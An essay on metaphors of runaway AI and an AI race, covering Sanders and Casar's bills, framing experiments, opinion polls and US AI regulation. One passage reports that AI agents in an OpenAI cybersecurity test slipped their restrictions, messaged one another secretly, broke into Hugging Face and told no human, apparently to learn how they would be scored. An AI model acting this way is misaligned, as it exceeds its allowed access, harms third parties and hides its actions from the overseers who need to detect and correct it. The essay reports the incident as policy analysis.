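The fear of machines that escape their makers is much older than AI. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner traced it through modern political thought. He argued that people build large technical systems through many separate decisions, drift into results nobody intended, and then adjust their goals to suit what the systems need. He didn't think the machines had wills of their own. In his reading of *Frankenstein*, Victor's great failing is that he abandons what he has made. Winner suggested, among other things, deliberately disconnecting technologies for a time to learn how much people had come to depend on them.

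In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the sociologist Anthony Giddens compared modern life to a juggernaut, a runaway engine that people can drive "to some extent" but that may rush out of their control. The ride is often exhilarating, and nobody in particular is to blame for it. Giddens therefore saw no use for an emergency stop and hoped that people could steer well enough to limit the dangers.

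Dario Amodei of Anthropic used a similar vehicle in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He thought that the forces behind AI progress were too powerful to halt, but that people could still influence the order in which they built things and how they introduced them. His way of steering was interpretability, research into what happens inside AI models. (By September 2026 he was asking the industry to slow down, which is still not the same as stopping.)

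Tegmark's group at MIT worked on interpretability for years, and he was the lead organiser of the first big conference on it there. He told the panel that he had decided to give up this research because people were much closer to building something they could lose control of than to understanding it. If he is right about the timing, steering the bus will come too late and only braking will work. But if interpretability improves quickly enough, braking would delay the benefits of AI for little gain in safety. Choosing between the train and bus metaphors can't settle this, because it depends on how fast interpretability is advancing compared with AI capabilities.

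Getting off the train is the hardest remedy to apply to AI. Franzen (2026), *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A resignation can warn other people, but it doesn't make the person who leaves safe if a crash would also kill those who never boarded.

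Sanders has also changed his metaphor, from a train to a car. In September, he said that a driver heading for a cliff has to do more than slow down a little: "You hit the brakes" (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Unlike the train he described in April, the car has working brakes and a driver who can reach them, which suits a senator trying to pass a bill. The new image also leaves less room for compromise, because slowing down is roughly what Amodei had proposed eleven days earlier.

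### What the bills would do

Sanders's data centre bill, which came five weeks before the train speech, would stop companies from building new AI data centres or upgrading existing ones. A facility counts as an AI data centre if companies use it to develop or run AI models at scale, or if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks that take at least 20 kilowatts each.

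The freeze would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. Federal officials would have to review AI products before release. Other laws would have to prevent job losses from AI, share the companies' wealth with the public, protect consumers' electricity bills and the climate, give local communities a veto over new data centres, rule out subsidies and guarantee union jobs. Only the review before release has much to do with a machine out of control, and someone who thought AI was fully under control could still want the other conditions.

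The bill would also slow the train eventually but not soon. It would limit new data centres, but existing ones would keep running, and companies could go on training better models in them. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objected that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and eliminate hundreds of thousands of high-wage jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The group has an obvious interest, but its point about capacity is hard to dismiss because the bill's definition is so broad.

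An incident in July 2026 gave Sanders stronger evidence. OpenAI was testing AI agents on difficult cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them off the internet, but more than 1,000 agents got around the restrictions and exchanged secret messages. Many of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) begins with lines from the agents' messages, such as "We should obey collective", and asks readers whether heroic soldiers wrote them. Sanders also points out that no agent told a human what was going on.

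The agents' motive was apparently more mundane than the eerie messages suggest. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, and that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI would score them. Agents that break into a real company to improve their scores have still escaped control in a meaningful sense. The two-week delay also weakens the case for any brake that depends on a person noticing that something is wrong. But the incident doesn't show that people would have been unable to stop the agents once they noticed, as the runaway train metaphor implies.

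Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on the 23rd. It contains four main measures:

- **A permanent ban on superintelligence.** The bill covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- **A ban on warning signs.** It would also outlaw any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify its own functions as examples.
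- **A pause on advanced AI.** This would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a federal charter, and approval before they released a system to the public.
- **Penalties and diplomacy.** Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". The government would have to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

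According to Stan, an "advanced" system is one trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that. The pause would therefore apply to models of a size that companies had been selling for three years.

Drafting the ban was also difficult. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. AI that only matches people is closer to what most researchers call AGI. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) reported that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day of the announcement, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as AGI. The early wording might have outlawed a product that had just gone on sale. News reports on the bill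 as introduced mention only systems that exceed people.

### Objections and replies

A runaway train is an accident, so the metaphor can make business decisions look like a natural disaster. Sanders counters that impression by blaming "AI oligarchs" by name, and he would send offenders to prison. Zeng also focused on people at the April panel. His institute had identified 94 classes of AI safety threat and found a counterpart for every one in human society, so he called AI "a mirror". But the metaphor still leaves out the danger that worries Franzen most, people using AI to oppress and kill other people. A government could do that with a perfectly obedient system, so making AI easier to control would not protect the victims.

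Other critics say that talk of doom flatters the companies by making their products sound almost limitlessly powerful. Walker reports the view that such talk is hype and distracts from harm on a human scale. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, argues that AI's problems are widespread and multiplying, but that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all". The findings in Sanders's data centre bill give this objection some support. They quote Elon Musk comparing AI to "summoning the demon", along with half a dozen executives predicting that AI will replace enormous numbers of workers. Investors can also read these warnings to workers as advertisements.

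The hype theory is harder to apply to the people who want the ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading labs endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thinks that the current path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The law might close their employers' most ambitious projects, so they are unlikely to have endorsed it to raise the share price, though they could still be mistaken about the danger.

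*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that Sanders acknowledged in a Senate speech in December that the experts' fears may be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". This is an argument for precaution, and a good one if the drawbacks are reasonable. His opponents dispute how serious the drawbacks of an open-ended pause would be.

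The most damaging complaint about the bill as written is that it would ban existing systems. In November Del Schlangen pointed out in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill lists six precursor traits, any one of which would make a system illegal. One of these traits is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their account the frontier labs already possess forbidden systems. Schlangen added that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

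Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology. A defender could go further and say that the bill is meant to cover some current systems, because a law that applied only on the verge of disaster would be useless. That position is coherent, but it means defending a ban on much of today's frontier AI in a bill whose title mentions only superintelligence.

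Some lawmakers have proposed milder measures. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks might attract Republicans, but the current bill uses that term only once and doesn't define it. On the day Sanders announced his ban, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish safety guidelines for AI agents. Common Dreams notes that the guidelines would be voluntary.

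The last objection is that if America brakes alone, China will take the lead. Tegmark told the panel that it made "absolutely no sense" to cite China as a reason to leave AI unregulated. He was talking about a chatbot that had urged a boy to "come home" to it before the boy killed himself. In that case he is surely right, because America would lose no strategic advantage by protecting children from chatbots, though it might lose some by pausing the most capable models. Casar responded to the demand that an international agreement come first by saying that no other industry sets its own rules according to its own tolerance for risk. This is a good answer to companies that want voluntary commitments, but it doesn't address what China would do during an American pause.

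The data centre bill offers a more direct answer, a ban on exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws. That would put pressure on China, though the bill, read literally, would probably also cut off most American allies. Sanders's broader reply is that an escaped superintelligence would be humanity's problem, whichever country built it. He compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear diplomacy with Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles bound both countries at once and let each inspect the other. That makes it a better precedent for the agreements that the superintelligence bill requires the government to seek than for the bill's pause, which would start in America whatever China did.

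## How metaphors of race and danger affect public opinion

When Bernie Sanders replaced his metaphor of a runaway train with one of a car that still has brakes, he presumably expected the new image to affect what his audience wanted done. Psychologists have tested whether metaphors have this effect, most thoroughly with metaphors for crime, and their results conflict. Evidence about AI comes mainly from opinion polls. They show that the public is cautious, but some also show that pollsters can easily make people look more cautious than they are.

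### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Both groups saw the same crime figures and then wrote down what Addison should do. Of those who read about a beast, 74% mainly suggested enforcement, such as hiring police or building jails, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest mainly suggested finding root causes or improving things like schools and the economy.

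These answers match what people say about real beasts and viruses. In a preliminary survey of 28 people, everyone who imagined a wild animal loose in a city wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. Everyone who imagined an epidemic wanted to find the source and stop the spread. People seem to apply the remedy that fits the metaphor to the problem it describes. The runaway train metaphor is supposed to suggest a brake in the same way.

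A second experiment, with 253 American adults online, changed only one word in the first sentence, calling crime either a "beast" or a "virus". Support for enforcement was again higher among those who read "beast" (71%) than among those who read "virus" (54%). Many participants had asked for more police, which could mean more arrests or more prevention, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified those answers according to what each person thought police officers were for. This widened the gap, to 59% against 37%. They note that these differences were larger than those between Democrats and Republicans.

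The position of the metaphor mattered too. When it opened the report, 40% of the beast group chose to investigate the police or prisons rather than schools or the economy, compared with 22% of the virus group. The same sentence made no significant difference when it came last, and neither did showing people the word "beast" or "virus" before a report that used neither. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that an early metaphor affects how readers interpret everything after it. If so, a title was an effective place for the White House to put "Winning the Race".

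Hardly any of the students noticed the metaphor's influence. Only 3% named it as important to their answer, and most pointed to the crime statistics. Researchers would therefore learn very little by asking voters whether talk of an AI race sways them.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found the effect again when people chose from a list of solutions instead of writing their own. But Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, found no effect in four follow-up experiments with a similar list. They added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", which the earlier studies lacked. They also tested a text without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have reinforced either metaphor.

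The first three experiments had about 250 participants each, giving them little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect. The fourth had 1,026, enough to detect one fairly reliably. Participants ranked five measures and were scored on how many of their top two involved enforcement.

| Opening sentence | Average enforcement score (0 to 2) | Ranked an enforcement measure first |
|---|---|---|
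| Crime is a problem | 1.10 | 56% |
| Crime is a beast | 1.05 | 53% |
| Crime is a virus | 1.09 | 55% |

People who read the beast version supported enforcement slightly less, though the differences are small enough to be chance. Reading about crime did change opinion, whichever version people read. In the two experiments that measured views before and after, the average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. Similarly, a speech that compares AI to a runaway train could increase support for regulation mostly by making listeners think about AI risk, in which case a speech without the metaphor would have worked about as well.

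Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, reported that public opinion on crime had since shifted and that the metaphors still had an influence. Such tests are hard to repeat when opinion shifts, because a remedy that once divided people may later appeal to nearly everyone.

The crime studies support the modest claim that a metaphor can sometimes change what people recommend. The 17-point gap from a single word is probably an overestimate, because it disappeared in a sample four times as large. Addison was also an easy case for the metaphor, since participants had no prior opinion about the city and didn't hear the other side. By contrast, Americans often hear about the race with China and the dangers of AI in the same news report.

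### From crime to climate and AI

Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) tested the word "race" in the context of climate change. Readers of an article about a "war" against climate change saw the problem as more urgent and dangerous than readers of an article about a "race" against it, and were more willing to change their own behaviour. This suggests that "race" may be the milder metaphor, and that Alexandr Wang's advertisement about an "AI War" might have had more force than the usual "race" slogan. The comparison is imperfect because a race against climate change has no human opponent, and much of the force of the AI race metaphor presumably comes from having China as a rival.

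Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early experiment on AI arms-race messages as part of a survey that the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) published. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, and each respondent had an equal chance of being assigned to any group in every experiment. These are good safeguards, but respondents answered more than four years before ChatGPT was released, so the results are a poor guide to how a voter would react now.

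Two larger, more recent studies from 2026 don't vary the metaphor. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put safety first than proposals that put innovation first. This effect was about four times as large as that of either of the other features.

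Respondents in the United States, where politicians have talked about a race for years, had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but too weakly to rule out chance. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Americans therefore seem to support a slowdown more firmly than they support a treaty to bring it about.

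Fear of AI does not always make people want restraint. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from decision support to machines that kill without human approval. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of these uses, except for fully autonomous lethal force, which was the least popular use in all nine countries. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. A survey of this kind can't show that fear causes the support, but the result is a reason to doubt that a frightening metaphor will make the public favor slowing down. A frightened listener may instead want the American military to have the technology first.

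None of these studies tests the runaway train metaphor, so the belief that it changes opinions about AI rests on analogy with crime and climate change. A direct test would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could give people the same news of a model release, with a race metaphor, a train metaphor or neither in the first sentence, then ask their views on safety testing, chip exports and a pause in AI development. Steen and colleagues calculated that about 1,000 participants would be enough to detect even a small effect in an experiment like theirs. It would be better to show some participants both metaphors, because that is closer to what voters encounter.

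### Polls that set speed against safety

Pollsters have often asked Americans to choose between moving fast on AI and moving carefully. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, describes one such question in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026). The question came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, and one of its answers mentioned the race with other countries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gave 1,004 likely voters pairs of longer statements. The institute, whose president is Max Tegmark, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Gallup asked a third version in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank Eric Schmidt founded after chairing the National Security Commission on AI.

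| Poll | The careful answer | The fast answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, July 2024 | "taking a careful, controlled approach" by keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with "extremely powerful AI" | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose care |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
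| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | "AI should serve people, not replace them", with protection for children, families and privacy | "AI progress should move fast", with narrow liability, and markets deciding what works | 80% to 10% |

The 2024 question is the only one of the three that mentions being first, and respondents in both parties still favored the cautious answer by a wide margin. But that answer was also about national security, so a respondent who worried about foreign adversaries could have chosen it for that reason. Respondents were therefore choosing between two ways of protecting America more than between protection and speed.

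The Future of Life Institute's question is more lopsided. Its careful statement combines human control, children, family relationships, privacy, corporate accountability and the concentration of power, so anyone who cared about one of these had a reason to choose it. People who choose the fast statement have to accept light regulation and limited liability for companies. It doesn't mention China, medicine or national defence, the reasons politicians usually give for speed. Someone who wanted the opposite result could write a fast statement about curing cancer before China does and a careful statement about federal paperwork.

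Gallup's question is the fairest of the three because each answer includes its drawback. The poll's sponsor also had little reason to want a cautious result, since Schmidt's commission had warned that America was in danger of falling behind. Gallup's finding that 80% favored keeping the rules is therefore better evidence than the same figure from the Future of Life Institute.

Questions that mention no trade-off produce even higher numbers. BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* reports that Sanders cited a finding that 97% of Americans want AI safety regulated, which it credits to surveys by Semafor and Gallup. A figure that high includes both people who want a licence for every model and people who would be happy with a label, so it is of little use in deciding what Congress should pass.

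Small changes in the answer options also matter. The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast and 30% thought the pace was fine. In another poll that year, 72% preferred to slow AI down and only 8% to speed it up. When the pollster gave more detail, support for speeding up rose to 15% while support for slowing down stayed at 72%, so the detail evidently moved people who had been undecided.

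Attributing a proposal to Bernie Sanders seems to affect support less than one might expect for such a divisive politician. In a poll by the research firm Verasight, over two-thirds of respondents supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan*. Support fell to 64% when the question attributed the plan to Sanders.

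### Where the 95% figure came from

At the Capitol panel in April 2026, Tegmark said that 95% of Americans oppose an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. Sanders told him soon afterwards, "I think you're right." Broadband Breakfast attributed the figure to Sanders, but the transcript that Pekingnology published shows that it was Tegmark's.

Tegmark had used a similar line six months earlier, saying in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure almost certainly comes from a poll the institute released at the same time. According to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), only 5% of 2,000 adults thought that such AI should be developed "as quickly as possible", and the 95%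 is the remainder.

The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show who the 95% were. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the poll, grouped the answers on superhuman AI in a way that allows this reconstruction:

| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is proven safe and controllable | 34% |
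| Ambiguous, in the firm's classification | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Remainder, presumably unsure | about 4% |

Only the first two groups, 64% of adults, clearly object to building superhuman AI under present conditions. Tegmark's 95% counts everyone who did not choose the fastest option, so it does not measure opposition to a race. It includes people who had no firm view and roughly one adult in nine who would leave the matter to ordinary business, which is close to what the labs say they are doing now.

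In the same poll, about 60% of respondents said that competing with other countries was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 59% said the same of superhuman AI. Many people evidently accept part of the race framing and still want proof of safety first. These views are compatible, but a politician could cite one without the other.

Respondents had also read a description of superhuman AI before answering. According to the description, many researchers thought AI might go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks, and critics warned of "extreme risks". It also mentioned "enormous benefits". Few people have a settled opinion about superhuman AI, so some explanation was necessary, but the answers came from people who had just read that text.

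Other polls support a figure of about two-thirds. In the Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll, 69% agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be made safe and the public strongly supports it, and 24% weren't sure. In September, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill that Sanders and Greg Casar had announced. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported a temporary pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, including 63% of Republicans, while 25% were opposed. These polls come from organisations that favour regulation, and none of the pollsters told respondents about the possible downsides of a pause. But the majority among Republicans is striking because the Republican president was telling them that slowing down would hand victory to China.

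### The 2026 midterms as a field test

Americans grew more worried about AI in the year or so before the November 2026 elections. The best evidence is that Quinnipiac University asked similar questions twice. In April 2025, 44% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good, and 69% said the government was doing too little to regulate it. Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, cites later Quinnipiac figures of 55% and 74%.

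Fear of extinction seems to have grown faster, but the poll questions differ. YouGov found in March 2025 that 37% of adults were concerned that AI could end the human race. By September 2026, a poll found that 63% feared AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). A later Politico poll, which Giella reports, found that about two in three saw at least a "moderate" risk of it. Part of the rise is probably real, since Hugging Face was attacked that summer and an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned in September. Part may come from wording, because a person can call a risk moderate without worrying much about it.

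The campaigns then tested these attitudes. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), had started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz. It opposed what it saw as excessive AI regulation, while other groups backed candidates who wanted stronger safety rules. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well.

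Giella reports that voters passed 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centres. Sanders called the result "an unmistakable message", but people have reasons to oppose data centres that have nothing to do with superintelligence. Gallup had found that 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area, and the law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on utility bills, lost jobs and children's use of chatbots. A voter could reject a nearby data centre because of the electricity bill and still want America to build them elsewhere to beat China.

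The candidates' results are even harder to interpret. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a group that had backed mostly Democrats would have looked successful whatever it said about AI. Campaign groups also choose which contests to enter, and one that spends on safe seats will have a better record than one that opposes popular incumbents, even if their advertisements are equally persuasive. An advertisement paid for by AI investors might not mention AI if another subject is more likely to defeat the candidate.

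Observers disagree about how much AI mattered. Giella calls opposition to data centres a major driver of votes, while Transformer wrote that AI did not seem to decide the outcome outside some local races and ballot measures. Both could be right if people felt strongly about the issue where a data centre was planned and much less strongly elsewhere.

To isolate the effect of a frame, a campaign would have to randomly assign voters in the same district to three groups. The first would get a message about a candidate that focuses on losing to China, the second would get one about the same candidate that focuses on losing control of AI, and the third would get no message. Campaigns run such experiments, but they have little reason to publish the results while their opponents could use them.

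## What race framing has done to regulation

Most Americans tell pollsters they would rather move carefully on AI, but the legislators and officials who write the rules constantly hear the argument that the United States is in a race with China. Since 2024, people who use that argument have helped weaken some rules and failed to stop others. They have also used it to justify some of the toughest AI controls any American government has imposed.

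### California's safety-testing bill

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause mass harm and be able to shut them down, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who didn't comply. Transformer describes it as the first American proposal to require safety testing before release.

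Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would help China take the lead and urged Californians to contact their assembly members. The assembly passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed it, as had Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress.

Newsom's stated objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost, whether or not they were used for anything risky, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor in that position would have listened to the industry even without competition from China.

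A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents within 15 days. DeepSeek had released R1 by then, so the argument about China was, if anything, stronger than in 2024. The bill's content seems to have mattered more to Newsom than competition with China.

### The attempt to override state laws

In Washington, the industry's allies tried to stop all such state laws at once. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations into a budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May 2025. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supporters warned that America would lose the AI arms race to China without the ban. In the Senate, Ted Cruz promoted a version that would have used federal broadband money to pressure the states. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on 1 July.

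Neither vote is a reliable measure of opinion. House members were voting on Donald Trump's whole package of taxes and spending, and in the Senate even Cruz voted for removal once the provision was certain to fail. Still, the race argument clearly failed to keep Republicans united. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee didn't want to give up laws protecting children or laws like her state's, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected to losing their powers.

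Three weeks later the White House published the AI Action Plan. Trump had asked for it in a January order that aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". OpenAI and Google both complained about state laws in their submissions, and Google asked outright for a federal rule to override those that affected frontier models. The plan discouraged state regulation and suggested that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding. It didn't need a vote because it consisted mostly of instructions to agencies. But the plan also called for federal testing of frontier models for national security risks and better enforcement of chip controls.

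In December 2025, soon after writing that America would lose its lead if fifty states had a say, Trump signed an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so this one directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. New York and California continued to pass laws on frontier models.

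Only Congress could do what the administration wanted across the board. On 20 March 2026 the White House released a framework that urged it to "preempt state AI laws" and regulate with a light touch, according to a critical column in The Progressive. Over 2025 and 2026, successive proposals in Congress offered companies steadily less attractive terms:

- The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws for ten years and put almost nothing in their place.
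- In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed blocking them for three years. Their draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.
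- In September Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws but also give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would let the federal government block the release of models it considered unsafe.

None of these had become law by mid-September, when *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as divided and inactive on AI. The race argument had helped keep preemption on the agenda for well over a year, but it had not been enough to get preemption through Congress without concessions.

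### When the race argument produced controls

Race framing sometimes favours more regulation. The chip controls of October 2022 restricted what some of America's most valuable companies could sell, and to whom. Biden's officials publicly justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses, and in private talked about keeping China from getting to advanced AI first. In spring 2025, after the Trump administration had tightened the limits, Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion in sales in a single quarter because of them. No American safety rule appears to have cost an AI company anything close to that.

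Concern about the Chinese military might have produced some controls even without the idea of a race to AGI. But concern about weapons alone would probably have led to narrower limits, because the chips used to train chatbots are mostly not used in missiles.

In the second case, the same argument first delayed a rule and then helped to justify a tougher measure. On 21 May 2026 Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes him as not wanting to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". According to a note by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), David Sacks, who was no longer the White House AI czar, had reportedly raised concerns. On 2 June Trump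 privately signed a scaled-back version.

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits America's lead partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It then sets up a review process that works roughly as follows:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests for how well AI models can carry out or defend against cyberattacks.
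2. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get early access, so that they can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool.

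Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that this leaves gaps if big developers decline or if 30 days is too short to find the danger. It also notes that some of the tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked, although the emphasis has moved from making AI systems safe to protecting computers and secrets from attack. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, still saw a sharp change of direction. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*, thought the order had created a framework for proper oversight but failed to make it compulsory.

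The administration's framework became nearly compulsory within ten days. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and didn't let them return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. In October the administration still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it.

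The Congressional Research Service's brief mention of the Anthropic case refers to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Even a government that wasn't racing anyone would worry about software that could break into banks and hospitals, so the race doesn't fully explain the US response. But it helps explain the use of export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. They let officials withhold a model on national security grounds without admitting that they regulate AI safety.

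Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) had already criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking, in which agencies publish a proposal, take comments and may have to defend the result in court. Later in the summer, the administration circulated a draft order for a more orderly approach, a self-regulatory body for frontier AI companies, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the effort had stalled.

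### Three assumptions behind deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University and the author of *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the deregulatory version of the race argument a name, the Regulation Sacrifice. Its supporters hold that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from regulating now, so a country should win first and tidy up later. Abiri doesn't dispute that there is a race. He asks whether dropping safety rules would help to win it, and argues that this depends on three assumptions:

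1. **Durable lead.** A burst of speed can create a technological gap that rivals can't quickly close.
2. **Low drag.** Despite the name, this is the assumption that safety rules cause a good deal of drag, so removing them would noticeably speed up development.
3. **Net strategic benefit.** Getting there first adds more to a country's security than hasty, lightly governed AI takes away.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index against the first. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. America had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and $109 billion of private investment in AI in 2024 to China's $9.3 billion. Abiri thinks the extra money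 produced such a small lead because AI gets cheaper quickly and ideas spread easily. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later, and nearly half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China.

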